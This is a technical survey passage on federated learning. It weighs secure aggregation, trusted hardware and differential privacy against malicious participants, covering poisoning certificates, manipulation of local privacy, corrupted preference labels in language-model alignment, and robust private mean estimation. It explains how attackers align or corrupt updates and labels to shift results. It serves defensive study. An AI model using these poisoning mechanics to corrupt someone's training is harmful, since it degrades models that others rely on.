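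*NOMAI* (2026) replaces the servers with committees that hold shares of each participant's gradient and check it before adding it to the total. It gives a norm bound as an example of a check. It defines a gradient as correct if it passes the check, so a gradient within the bound counts as correct even if its direction was chosen to do harm. More generally, any gradient that passes a check on a trusted server will also pass the same check on shares.

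### Inspecting sums over small groups

Combining bucketing with secure aggregation is a compromise with less overhead, since it requires no special proofs. Each group of participants runs the protocol separately, and the server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the groups' sums.

Larger groups hide each participant's update better, but one attacker can corrupt the sum for a whole group. With n participants and f attackers, groups must be smaller than n/(2f) to guarantee that most sums contain no malicious updates. With 100 participants and five attackers, the limit is nine per group. With ten hospitals and one attacker, it is four. If the server colludes with one member of a group of four, it can subtract that member's update and learn the sum of the other three.

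Grouping also makes attacks harder to notice. Suppose honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and a malicious update lies 6 away from their mean. On its own, the malicious update is an obvious outlier. In a group of nine, it shifts the group's average by 6/9, or about 0.67, while the averages of honest groups vary with a standard deviation of 1/3. The corrupted group's average is then only two standard deviations out, but the attacker shifts the overall average as much as without grouping.

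Rejecting a group also discards its honest members' updates, and it does not identify the attacker. Reshuffling the groups every round would help to identify the attacker, but it exposes everyone else in the same way. If the participants from the first example form pairs in turn and their numbers stay the same, the server receives the sums 2 + 5 = 7, 2 + 4 = 6 and 5 + 4 = 9, and can calculate the first participant's number as (7 + 6 − 9)/2 = 2. Fixed groups prevent this, but an honest hospital grouped with an attacker may then lose its influence in every round.

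Participants must also trust the server to form the groups fairly, because a server that controls who is in each group could put its target among accomplices.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can sign a statement of exactly which program is running. This protected area is called a trusted execution environment. The server's program can work on decrypted data inside it, while the server's operator sees only the output.

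On 2 October 2026, Google Research announced a federated learning system built on this idea. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Google already uses to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of computing updates. With the data they send a policy that lists the only programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The programs train the model, add noise for differential privacy and release the result.

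This departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which records stay on the device. Google's researchers had already proposed a new definition of it in 2024, based on participants' control over how their data is used rather than on where the computation takes place.

Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. Outsiders can also read the log, inspect the training program, check how it adds noise, and rebuild the surrounding software from source code to confirm that it matches what is running. With the previous system, a determined phone owner could examine the software on the phone but not what the server did. Some inputs remain secret, including settings and any proprietary processing of each user's data, but auditors can see how the published program uses them.

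The new system also trains better models at the same level of privacy. Because all the data is available before training starts, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly instead of depending on which phones are charging.

| | Previous system | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million, over 38 days | 17.8 million, collected in about 6 days |
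| Most rounds one phone took part in (English model, 5,000 rounds) | 8 | 3 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same privacy | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy loss of the English models in a live test (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time of those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live test, with 3.5 million phones in each arm, typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions were about the same for both models. Daly and colleagues describe the new privacy budget as three times smaller, measured in zCDP, an alternative to ε. By the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7, which is less than a twofold improvement.

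Restarts after a crash need special care because an operator who could rerun a finished round with fresh noise could average the two results and shrink the noise by 29%. Google's key service therefore records what a program has released and blocks a restart from any earlier point. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2026) also name the information carried from round to round as the main obstacle to protecting this kind of training from a malicious server. They combine trusted hardware with audits by participants.

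Google's system is not designed to stop malicious participants. Daly and colleagues mention poisoning only in connection with Intel's OpenFL, which puts trusted hardware on the participants' machines so that the server can verify which code produced an update. The new design should still help somewhat, because the server's program computes the gradients, so an attacker can no longer send an arbitrary one and has to corrupt the data instead. A phone that takes part in three rounds also cannot sustain an attack that needs 75. Someone with thousands of fake or hijacked phones could still upload poisoned text, and Google's engineers could not look at it. The engineers could add a robust rule to the training program, where it would run on unencrypted data at ordinary speed and outsiders could confirm that it was there.

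Participants have to trust the chip makers, and someone has to read the logs. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) states that the guarantees depend on hardware from AMD, Intel and others working correctly. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. A successful attack would expose the training data, which is worse than exposing gradients as in earlier systems. The decryption keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, which limits how much an attacker could read. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, so there is no evidence yet about large language models.

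Other designs put less at risk if the hardware fails. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a system for farms, keeps the records on each farm and sends only model weights to the trusted server, so a breach there would reveal the weights but not the raw data. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, which computes statistics rather than training models, combines trusted hardware with cryptographic secure aggregation to reduce the trust users must place in any single party.

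## Differential privacy: what clipping and noise do against each threat

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server, but the finished model can still reveal who contributed to it. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise to what the server releases. The standard method also clips every update to a maximum length, so some researchers have hoped that a private system would resist poisoning without a separate defense.

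### Private federated averaging

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe the method for a trusted server. The server first clips each update to a length of at most C. It then adds up the results, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and divides by the number of participants in the round:

new θ = θ + (1/n) · (Σᵢ clip(uᵢ) + noise)

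Here uᵢ is participant i's update, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier. Adding or removing one participant changes the sum by at most C, so if everyone takes part, z alone determines how private the round is. Replacing one participant's update can change the sum by up to 2C. A system that defines privacy by replacement therefore needs twice as much noise for the same ε, and the ε values of two systems are directly comparable only if both use the same definition.

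C is hard to choose because setting it too low reduces the influence of participants with long updates, who often have unusual data, while setting it too high adds noise, which grows in proportion to C. Avent and colleagues list it as an open question how C and the noise should depend on the model's size and the share of malicious devices.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Suppose everyone takes part in all 100 rounds and z is 10. By the classical formula, each round has an ε of about 0.57 with δ = 10⁻⁷. Adding these over the 100 rounds gives a total ε of about 57 with δ = 10⁻⁵, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

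Xie and colleagues use a more precise method, Rényi differential privacy. It measures the loss at a chosen order a, which can be any number above 1. Gaussian noise costs a/(2z²) per round, and the costs of T rounds simply add up. The total then converts back to an ordinary ε:

ε = Ta/(2z²) + ln((a − 1)/a) − (ln δ + ln a)/(a − 1)

This holds for every a, so the server can pick the value that gives the smallest ε. In the example, a = 5.5 gives an ε of about 4.7. The training and the noise are the same as before, but this calculation bounds the privacy loss much more tightly.

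Choosing participants at random reduces the privacy loss further, as long as the choice stays secret, because an observer doesn't know whether a given person took part. If each person has a 1% chance of joining a round, an ε of 0.57 for that round falls to about 0.008. This reduction does not apply when the server has to take whichever phones are charging, because that choice is not random.

Hospitals that want to protect individual records can instead clip and add noise during their own training. Xie and colleagues show that the ε for the whole federation is then the largest ε of any participant, not the sum, because each record belongs to only one participant. This argument does not cover a patient with records at two hospitals, because that patient's privacy losses add up.

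### What the noise costs

After the server divides by n, the noise in each coordinate is zC/n. The table gives examples for z = 10 and C = 1, where the honest average has a length of at most 1.

| Participants per round | Noise per coordinate | Total length of the noise, 10,000 parameters | Total length, 1.66 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,290 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
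| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

With ten hospitals, the noise in each parameter is as large as the longest update a hospital may send. More rounds don't help if every hospital takes part in every round. Over T rounds, steady progress grows in proportion to T, while independent noise grows in proportion to √T. But keeping the total ε fixed requires z to grow with √T too, which cancels the advantage. The remaining options are more participants, fewer trained parameters or a weaker guarantee.

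Practical evidence fits this arithmetic. In Google's live keyboard test, models with an ε of about 8.3 and 4.7 worked about equally well for typists, but both were trained on data from millions of phones. Both were also private, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy they lost compared with a non-private model. For ten hospitals, hiding each hospital's whole contribution is probably impractical with a model of this size, and protecting single records is more realistic.

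### Does privacy bring robustness for free?

Avent and colleagues point out that clipping updates, averaging them and adding noise also defends against poisoning. This improves on a plain average, which one participant can shift by any amount. With 1,000 participants and a clipping bound of C = 1, replacing one update moves the average by at most 0.002. Replacing 100 updates moves it by at most 0.2, but the attackers can do this in every round. Honest updates often point in different directions and partly cancel, so a shift of 0.2 may be larger than the honest average.

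Noise masks one attacker's influence much better than a group's. Suppose these 1,000 participants train for 100 rounds with z = 10. A malicious participant who pushes the model in the same direction every round contributes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 in total. The noise in that direction adds up to about 0.1 as well, so the push is hard to distinguish from noise. Ten attackers contribute 1, ten times the noise, and 100 attackers contribute 10. The total noise across all parameters is much larger, but very little of it lies in the direction the attackers chose. Honest updates may still pull the model back, but that correction does not come from differential privacy.

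C also has to be large enough to leave honest updates unclipped. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, honest points lay about 100 from their mean, so a limit that leaves them unclipped also allows attackers who make up 10% of contributors to shift the average by 10.

Clipping and noise have had mixed results against backdoors in experiments. Avent and colleagues cite early work in which these defenses had some success, and later work in which backdoors triggered by rare inputs got past them. Rare inputs were also the easiest targets in the earlier tests of length limits.

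### Certificates against poisoning

Differential privacy gives a guarantee against poisoning that holds whatever the attacker does. Changing k records is like changing one record k times, so, apart from δ, it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). This is called group privacy. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one record and 22,000 for ten.

The δ grows too. The bound that Xie and colleagues use multiplies it by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records. For ten records at ε = 1, that factor is about 12,800, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.13. This bound is tighter than the one quoted earlier from Karmitsa and colleagues. For 20 records at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives a δ of 0.034 instead of 0.44.

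*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses group privacy to bound what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a spam filter trained on clean data would catch a certain message 90% of the time, averaged over the randomness of training. If δ is zero, an attacker who changes k records cannot push this rate below 90% × e^(−kε).

| Records changed | Lowest possible catch rate, ε = 0.1 | Lowest possible catch rate, ε = 1 |
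|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.004% |
| 50 | 0.6% | practically zero |

Gaussian noise always comes with a positive δ, which weakens the guarantee further. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee disappears at twelve records. These figures are worst cases. Ma, Zhu and Hsu tried attacks that did less damage than the theory allows, but could not say whether the theory is too pessimistic or better attacks exist.

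Xie and colleagues carried this over to federated learning, where k counts malicious participants instead of records. They also asked when an attack cannot change a prediction at all. Let p₁ be the model's average confidence in its first choice and p₂ its average confidence in the runner-up. If δ is negligible, the prediction stays the same as long as the number of malicious participants is below

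K = ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε)

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, K is 1.1 at ε = 1, so the certificate covers one malicious participant. At ε = 0.1 it covers ten. At ε = 4.7, the lower of the two values in Google's test, it covers none, even if the model is 99% confident.

The formula does not depend on the total number of participants. Certifying against ten malicious participants is as hard in a system of a million as in a system of a hundred, although the larger system can tolerate a smaller ε. In a system with ten million phones, certifying a prediction against 0.01% of them, or 1,000 phones, would require an ε of about 0.001.

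An operator can use the certificate even if attackers are already present, because the definition treats the clean and the poisoned dataset alike. If the current system's prediction passes the test, removing any group smaller than K would not have changed it. But p₁ and p₂ are averages over all the models that training could have produced, so estimating them means training many times, and each run uses more of the privacy budget.

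In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, a smaller ε always lowered the guaranteed limit on what an attacker could achieve, but the number of certified predictions was highest at a moderate ε. At smaller values, noise made the model less sure of its top prediction. A model that ignores its data has an ε of zero and nobody can poison it, but it is useless. The certificates also covered fewer attackers when participants had very different data, because the model was less accurate.

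Differential privacy therefore provides some robustness, but this is provable against only a handful of malicious participants at best. A designer who expects more attackers still needs a robust aggregation rule or some other defence.

### Local privacy can make poisoning easier

In the methods above, a trusted server adds the noise after the malicious updates arrive. In local DP, participants add the noise themselves, so a malicious participant can leave it out. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that this makes local DP much easier to manipulate than a system without privacy.

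The coin survey from the introduction shows why. Its general form is randomised response, in which a participant gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. When ε is small, people who have cheated say "yes" only slightly more often than people who have not. To recover the true share of cheaters, the analyst has to stretch this small difference by a factor of

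c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This also magnifies the effect of malicious answers. The table shows how the estimated share of cheaters changes if 1% of the participants, none of whom has cheated, try to raise it. They can pretend to have cheated but still flip the coins, or ignore the coins and say "yes".

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Factor c(ε) | Shift if they lie but flip the coins | Shift if they always say "yes" |
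|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 2 | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.1 | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20 | 1 point | 10.5 points |

Stronger privacy therefore gives each attacker more influence. The attackers also can't be identified, because "yes" is an ordinary answer. Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that no analysis of the answers can reliably solve this problem, and that every local protocol in which participants send a single message has the same weakness. About √n attackers among n participants, such as 1,000 in a million, are enough to cause as much error as the randomisation.

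The problem gets worse when there are more possible answers. If each person reports one word from a dictionary of d words, attackers can distort the estimated frequencies by about √d/ε times as much as they could by lying about their word. For the 9,502 words in the Gboard model and ε = 1, this factor is almost 100, so roughly 1% of participants could make the results worthless, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

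The damage attackers can do also depends on the protocol. In the simplest one, each participant sends a randomised bit for every word in the dictionary. Attackers can do about √d times more damage to this protocol, where d is the number of words, than to the best ones, which are just as accurate when everyone is honest. The best protocols usually reduce each participant's message to a single bit, which limits how much an attacker can influence the result.

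For gradients, the best protocols limit the damage a malicious participant can do to about 1/ε times what it could do by lying about its data. Plain Gaussian noise can be far worse. In the earlier example with ε = 0.5, a participant who hid a number alone needed noise with a standard deviation of about 19. If participants add this much noise to each coordinate of an update with 10,000 parameters, an ordinary message has a length of about 1,900, so the server has to accept messages that long. A malicious participant can skip the noise and send a message of that length in a single direction, which a length check would not catch. Among 1,000 participants, this moves the average by 1.9, compared with at most 0.002 when a trusted server does the clipping.

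Cheu and colleagues recommend ensuring that participants randomise, for example by having the device prove which software it is running. They also recommend cryptographic methods that imitate a trusted server, so that each participant can add less noise. Both approaches reintroduce the overhead and trust assumptions of secure aggregation and trusted hardware.

### Before or after the noise

In local DP, the attacker's advantage depends on whether they act before or after the randomisation. An attacker who types a false answer into a properly working app acts before it, so the app randomises that answer like any other and the attacker gains nothing from the privacy protection. An attacker who modifies the app or sends messages directly acts after it and gains the factor c(ε). Attackers don't have this choice in central DP, because labels can only be corrupted before the server's privacy step,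 as *SquareχPO* (2025) notes.

Recent work applies this distinction to the human preferences that companies use to train language models. People label the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they prefer. These labels can reveal sensitive information, such as someone's attitude to financial risk, so a participant can protect them with randomised response.

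Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analysed corruption before and after randomisation, both for training with a separate reward model (RLHF) and for training directly on the preferences (DPO). Their method corrects for the randomisation by shifting and scaling the labels. At ε = 0.5, a label of 1 counts as 2.54 and a label of 0 as −1.54, so an attacker who changes a label after the randomisation moves the total by 4.08 instead of 1. This factor is c(0.5). In their bounds, the error due to corruption is larger by the same factor when the corruption comes after the randomisation.

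They proved this for simplified, linear models, then tested it on GPT-2 Large with 1,697 invented financial questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer. Another language model judged how often the model's answers after preference training were better than its answers before, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels corrupted before randomisation | 69.6% | 64.4% |
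| 10% of labels corrupted after randomisation | 65.4% | 58.6% |

With ε = 0.5 and no corruption, the figure was 65.8%. Corruption before randomisation lowered it by 1.4 percentage points, and corruption after randomisation lowered it by 7.2. The later corruption did more harm because it left more labels wrong. Randomisation alone makes 38% of the labels wrong. Corruption raises this to 40% if it comes first, because randomisation flips some of the corrupted labels back, and to 44% if it comes second.

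The evidence is limited, though. Each figure is an average over five runs, and at ε = 1 the results varied by about five points between runs, more than the difference between the two orders. The difference at ε = 0.5 is more convincing. In the same test, stronger privacy lowered the win rate even without corruption, from 65.8% at ε = 0.5 to 59.0% at ε = 0.1.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) tightens the theory and no longer assumes linear models. If a fraction α of the labels is corrupt, the error they cause is proportional to α when the corruption happens before the privacy noise is added, and to c(ε)α when it happens after. The earlier bounds for the same algorithm were √α and √(c(ε)α). For α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the new terms are 0.01 and 0.2, and the old ones were 0.1 and 0.45. The new bounds are the best possible, up to a factor that depends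 on how well the data cover the answers a good model would give. The algorithm does not require α or the order as input, and a variant works when new preferences are collected during training.

The order matters much less when privacy is weak. At ε = 5, c(ε) is about 1.01, so an attacker gains almost nothing by tampering with the randomised label. At ε = 0.1, the gain is much larger, so the operator has good reason to protect the randomising software from the people who use it.

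Both analyses let the attacker change only the labels. Zhou and colleagues allow the attacker to choose which labels to change after seeing the data, while Weng and colleagues assume that each label is corrupted at random. Neither covers an attacker who also writes the prompts or the answers, as the malicious participants did in the attacks on safety training described earlier.

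## Getting both when the server is trusted

A trusted server can throw out suspicious contributions before adding noise, since only what it publishes has to be private. But the choice of what to throw out depends on the data, so that choice can leak private information too.

Researchers have achieved both privacy and robustness mainly for one basic task, estimating a mean. Each of n people contributes a record of d numbers. The honest records come from a single distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1 in every direction. An attacker looks at all the records and replaces a fraction α of them with any values. The server must publish an estimate of the honest mean that is both accurate and differentially private. A round of federated training is the same task if each record is a participant's update, although real updates rarely come from a single distribution.

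### Removing records that line up

Bad records can each look ordinary and still shift the average a long way, but only if they line up in some direction and inflate the variance there. Iterative filtering looks for that inflated variance. In the version that Liu and colleagues build on, the server repeats four steps:

1. It finds the direction v in which the remaining records vary most. If the variance along v is close to 1, it stops and returns the average.
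2. It scores each record by its squared distance from the average along v.
3. It draws a random number Z between 0 and 1.
4. It removes every record that scores at least Z times the highest score, as long as the record is also among the top 2α of scores.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are bad and lie at 100 along v, while the honest ones lie around 0. The average is then 10. Each bad record scores 90² = 8,100, and an honest record scores at most about 13² = 169. Any Z above about 0.02 removes all the bad records and none of the honest ones.

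The stopping rule limits the damage from bad records that survive. If a fraction α of the records lie at distance s along v, they shift the average by αs and add about αs² to the variance. The server stops once the extra variance is about α·log(1/α), so s can be at most about √log(1/α) and the shift at most about α√log(1/α). This is the same order of error given earlier for PRIME. SMEA uses the same inflated variance but has to try every possible group of records, while filtering needs at most about d passes.

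### Why adding noise at the end fails

Iterative filtering is hard to make private by adding noise to the final average. The amount of noise depends on how far that average can move when one record changes, and nobody can usefully bound this for iterative filtering. In the example, replacing one honest record with one at 910 raises the highest score from 8,100 to about 810,000. With Z = 0.5, the filter then removes only the new record and keeps the 100 bad ones that it would otherwise have removed.

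Private training avoids a similar problem by adding noise in every round, so each new model is already private when the next round starts. This does not work for filtering, which passes a set of surviving records from one step to the next. That set may change completely, and there is no way to mask such a change comparable to adding noise to a number.

PRIME, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, publishes only a few noisy statistics about the set: how many records survive, their average, their largest variance and its direction. A simple version of the method works as follows.

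Before filtering, the server uses noisy histograms to find a box that contains the honest records, and moves any record outside the box to its edge. This limits the effect of any one record, and nobody needs to know beforehand roughly where the mean lies. The server then filters as before, but uses the noisy average and direction, and a threshold that no longer depends on the highest score in the data. Liu and colleagues prove that if two datasets differ in one record, the surviving sets also differ in at most one record after any number of these steps, provided the published statistics are the same. The record at 910 can no longer prevent the other bad records from being removed. The server can therefore set the noise for each published statistic in the usual way and add up the privacy losses.

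The simple version may need about d passes, because attackers can scatter their records over many directions and the fixed threshold has to be so high that each pass may remove very little. Each pass uses some of the privacy budget, so more passes require more noise. PRIME cuts the number of passes to about (log d)², which is 85 instead of 10,000 when d = 10,000, ignoring constants. It scores records in all directions at once, giving more weight to directions where earlier passes found excess variance. It then chooses a better threshold from a noisy histogram of the scores, so that each pass removes a fixed share of the excess.

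### How many records it takes

The table shows the number of records needed for an error of about α, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example uses d = 10,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1.

| Protection | Records needed | First term | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness only | d/α² | 1 million | – |
| Privacy only | d/α² + d/(αε) | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Both, exponential-time method | d/α² + d/(αε) | 1 million | 100,000 |
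| Both, PRIME | d/α² + d^1.5/(αε) | 1 million | 10 million |
| Both, simple version | d/α² + d²/(αε) | 1 million | 1 billion |

In this example, PRIME needs far more records for privacy than for accuracy. The privacy and accuracy terms are equal when ε = α√d, which is 10 here, so PRIME needs few extra records only if the privacy guarantee is weak or d is small. The privacy term also includes a factor of log(1/δ), which is about 18 for δ = 10⁻⁸.

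The exponential-time method, also by Liu and colleagues, relies on a property called resilience. A set of records is resilient if removing any small fraction of them barely moves the average. The server first checks, with some noise, whether most of the data is resilient, and returns no answer if it isn't. If it is, one record can have only a small effect, so the server can add much less noise. It then picks an answer at random, strongly favouring those close to a trimmed mean of the data in every direction.

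This method needs no more records than the known minimum for privacy alone, up to logarithmic factors, so Liu and colleagues conclude that there is "no extra statistical cost" to having both protections. That conclusion doesn't cover computation. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the method would have to consider more than 10^10,000 candidate answers, so nobody can run it. The result also assumes independent records from one distribution with known variances, and the bad records still cause an error of about α no matter how much data there is.

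PRIME's guarantee covers only values of α below an unspecified constant that is less than 0.1, so it does not cover one malicious hospital in ten. The simulations in which its error stayed level as d increased used ε = 20, δ = 0.01 and a million records. That δ is 10,000 times larger than 1/n, so these simulations show that the filter works but not that it works with meaningful privacy. In another simulation, with only ten dimensions, PRIME's error began to rise once ε fell below about 0.05, because it has to divide its privacy budget among many statistics. An ordinary private mean tolerated a lower ε before noise dominated its error. When ε is too low for PRIME, Liu and colleagues advise collecting more data or giving up on filtering.

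### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

PRIME makes each step of one robust method private. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently show how to make any robust estimator private without relying on how it works internally. The server scores each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to produce it. The server then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

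If the records are the numbers 1 to 9 and the robust estimator is the median, the estimate is 5. Raising the median to 6 takes one changed record, raising it to 7 takes two, and raising it to 9 takes four. With ε = 1 and outputs limited to whole numbers from 1 to 9, the server returns 5 about 27% of the time and a number from 4 to 6 about 60% of the time. With more data, the server returns the true median much more often. With a hundred copies of each number, raising the median to 6 takes about 50 changes, so the server is less likely to return 6 than 5 by a factor of about e²⁵.

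The method is private because changing one record changes every score by at most 1. Each answer's weight and the sum of the weights then each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The method is accurate because a robust estimator moves far only if many records change, so distant answers have high scores and are unlikely to be chosen.

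The number of dimensions matters because there are far more distant answers than nearby ones. Doubling the radius of a ball in d dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^d. The server avoids the distant answers only if the penalty for changing a fraction α of the records outweighs this factor, so αnε must be larger than d, up to a constant. This means n must be at least about d/(αε), which is the privacy term in the table.

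A robust estimator is not private by itself. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness is guaranteed only for data that was well behaved before the attack. Privacy also has to hide changes to ordinary records, and a robust estimator may ignore outliers but react strongly to a record in the middle. For example, the median of 0, 0, 1, 1 and a fifth number equals the fifth number when it is between 0 and 1, but stays at 1 however far that number rises above 1.

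### When privacy brings robustness

The reverse conversion also works, but usually protects against few malicious records. Asi and colleagues show that in low dimensions, the best possible error under ε-differential privacy equals, up to a logarithmic factor, the best possible error when roughly 1/ε records are corrupt. At ε = 0.1, that is about ten records, regardless of the dataset's size. In d dimensions, the two errors can differ by a factor of up to about d.

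Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, worked out when a private algorithm can withstand a fixed share of bad records. Suppose it gives a bad answer with probability p on clean data. By group privacy, an attacker who changes k records can raise this probability to at most about

e^(εk) · (p + kδ)

With 10,000 records, ε = 1 and 1% of the records corrupt, k is 100 and e^(εk) is about 3 × 10⁴³. The bound is useful only if p and δ are far smaller than 10⁻⁴³, but designers normally choose δ closer to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸. Repeating an algorithm until it succeeds is the usual way to make it more reliable, but each repetition uses more of the privacy budget.

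Some private algorithms, including many of the theoretically best ones, are reliable enough. Hopkins and colleagues' algorithms fail with a probability as low as e^(−d) without needing noticeably more data.

### Which gaps have closed

The general conversion is slow because scoring an answer requires searching through every way of altering the data. For some important problems, Hopkins and colleagues avoid this search by using robust estimators based on the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search with a larger but solvable optimisation problem. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. For records with known variances, it needs about d/α² + d/(αε) + log(1/δ)/ε records. This closes the gap that PRIME left open in 2021, and the privacy term in the example falls from 10 million back to about 100,000.

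Progress was even greater for Gaussian data with unknown variances and correlations, which the server must estimate along with the mean. The 2021 algorithm of Kothari and colleagues was among the first to do this privately and robustly in polynomial time, but the number of records it needed grew as d⁸. Later methods reduced this to d^3.5, and Hopkins and colleagues reduced it to d². For d = 100, these factors are 10¹⁶, 10⁷ and 10⁴.

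Other gaps probably cannot be closed, including one in estimating a mean with only k non-zero coordinates out of d. Georgiev and Hopkins show that about k·log d records are enough if computing time is unlimited. They also give evidence that a fast private algorithm needs about k² records if it is to be reliable enough to be robust too. For k = 100 and d = 10,000, these amounts are about 900 and 10,000 records. The evidence depends on a conjecture that hidden structure in random graphs is hard to find.

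Another gap appears when the server estimates the average of the records it holds instead of the mean of the distribution they came from. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that privacy adds an error of about d/(εn) with unlimited computing time, and that fast algorithms have a further error of about d^0.75/(ε^0.5·n^0.75). The paper gives evidence that no fast algorithm that fails extremely rarely can avoid this second error. With d = 10,000, a million records and ε = 1, the two errors are 0.01 and 0.03. Both are smaller than the distance of about 0.1 between the average and the true mean, so the gap hardly matters to someone who wants the true mean. It could matter more in federated learning, where the usual target is the average of the honest participants' updates.

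Polynomial-time algorithms can also be impractical. Georgiev and Hopkins call an algorithm "truly efficient" only if it avoids the large optimisation problems involved in sum-of-squares methods. *Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation* (Ramsay, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the field and proposes a simpler method called the balloon mean.

The balloon mean starts with a very large ball that should contain the true mean. The server moves any record that lies outside the ball to the ball's surface, then publishes a noisy average. Next, it centres a small ball on that average and expands it until a noisy count shows that it contains a chosen share of the records. The server repeats both steps with the new ball, and three or four rounds were enough in the simulations. The chosen share works like the trimming fraction in a trimmed mean, so a server that expects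 30% of the records to be bad would choose about 70%.

In simulations with up to 128 dimensions and 5,000 records, the balloon mean withstood 10% bad records better than three other private estimators, especially in higher dimensions. But the simulated outliers came from a shifted and more spread-out distribution, which is not the hardest attack. Ramsay's bound on the error due to bad records is larger than the expected optimum by a factor of √d, because the ball will include bad records that line up at an ordinary distance from the mean. Ramsay suggests adding a private filtering step, which would bring the method closer to PRIME. For now, a designer has to choose between simple methods that such aligned records can defeat and methods that stop them but need far more data or computation.

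### From one mean to a whole training run

Training requires hundreds of private averages in a row, from participants whose data differ. ByzULDP, an algorithm by Xiang and colleagues, does this with user-level privacy. A round has four steps:

1. Each participant computes a gradient, clips it to a length of at most C, and updates a running average mᵢ of its gradients, which it sends to the server.
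2. The server mixes each mᵢ with the noisy result R that it published in the previous round, to get βR + (1 − β)mᵢ.
3. It takes the trimmed mean of these mixtures, coordinate by coordinate.
4. It adds Gaussian noise, publishes the result and uses it to update the model.

The first running average is the momentum described earlier, which reduces the random variation that attackers can hide in. The second, on the server, reduces the noise needed for privacy. R is already private, so reusing it causes no further privacy loss, and each participant now affects only a share 1 − β of its mixture. With β = 0.99, the server needs a hundredth of the noise in each round. R also carries noise from earlier rounds, so the server in effect averages the noise over many rounds, and the noise in each published result falls only to about 7% of what it would be without the mixing.

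Xiang and colleagues call this server momentum essential. Without it, their bound on the damage from noise grows without limit as training continues. A bound can be too pessimistic, so this alone would not prove that training fails, but performance also depended on momentum in their experiments.

The trimmed mean needs more noise than a plain average. It drops the f highest and f lowest of the n values, so each remaining value counts for 1/(n − 2f) instead of 1/n. With 1,000 participants, the formula that Xiang and colleagues use requires 2% more noise if the server allows for ten malicious participants, 27% more for 100, and 2.2 times as much for 250. Allowing for more attackers than there are therefore reduces accuracy, even when nobody attacks.

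### The least error any method can achieve

Xiang and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm with user-level privacy. On the hardest problems, the squared length of the average honest gradient at the final model is at least of the order of

(f/n)·G² + (1 + f/n) · d·G²·ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

The first term is the familiar error that malicious participants cause when honest ones disagree. The second is the error that privacy adds, which malicious participants multiply by 1 + f/n. The table gives both terms, without their constants, for d = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

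| Participants | Malicious | First term | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 G² | 1.0 G² |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 G² | 0.0001 G² |

Adding participants greatly reduces the privacy term in the bound but does not reduce the effect of a fixed share of attackers. With 1,000 participants and no attackers, the privacy term would be 0.74 G². Having 100 attackers among them raises it by 36%, mostly because only 900 honest participants remain. The factor 1 + f/n alone would raise it by only 10%, and it cannot exceed 1.5. Because the bound omits constants, a factor this small means little by itself. The more useful conclusion is that attackers need not increase the privacy term much when the server is trusted.

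The bound does not depend on the number of records per participant because, in the worst case, a participant's records are all copies of one another and more of them do not help. Results may be better with real participants.

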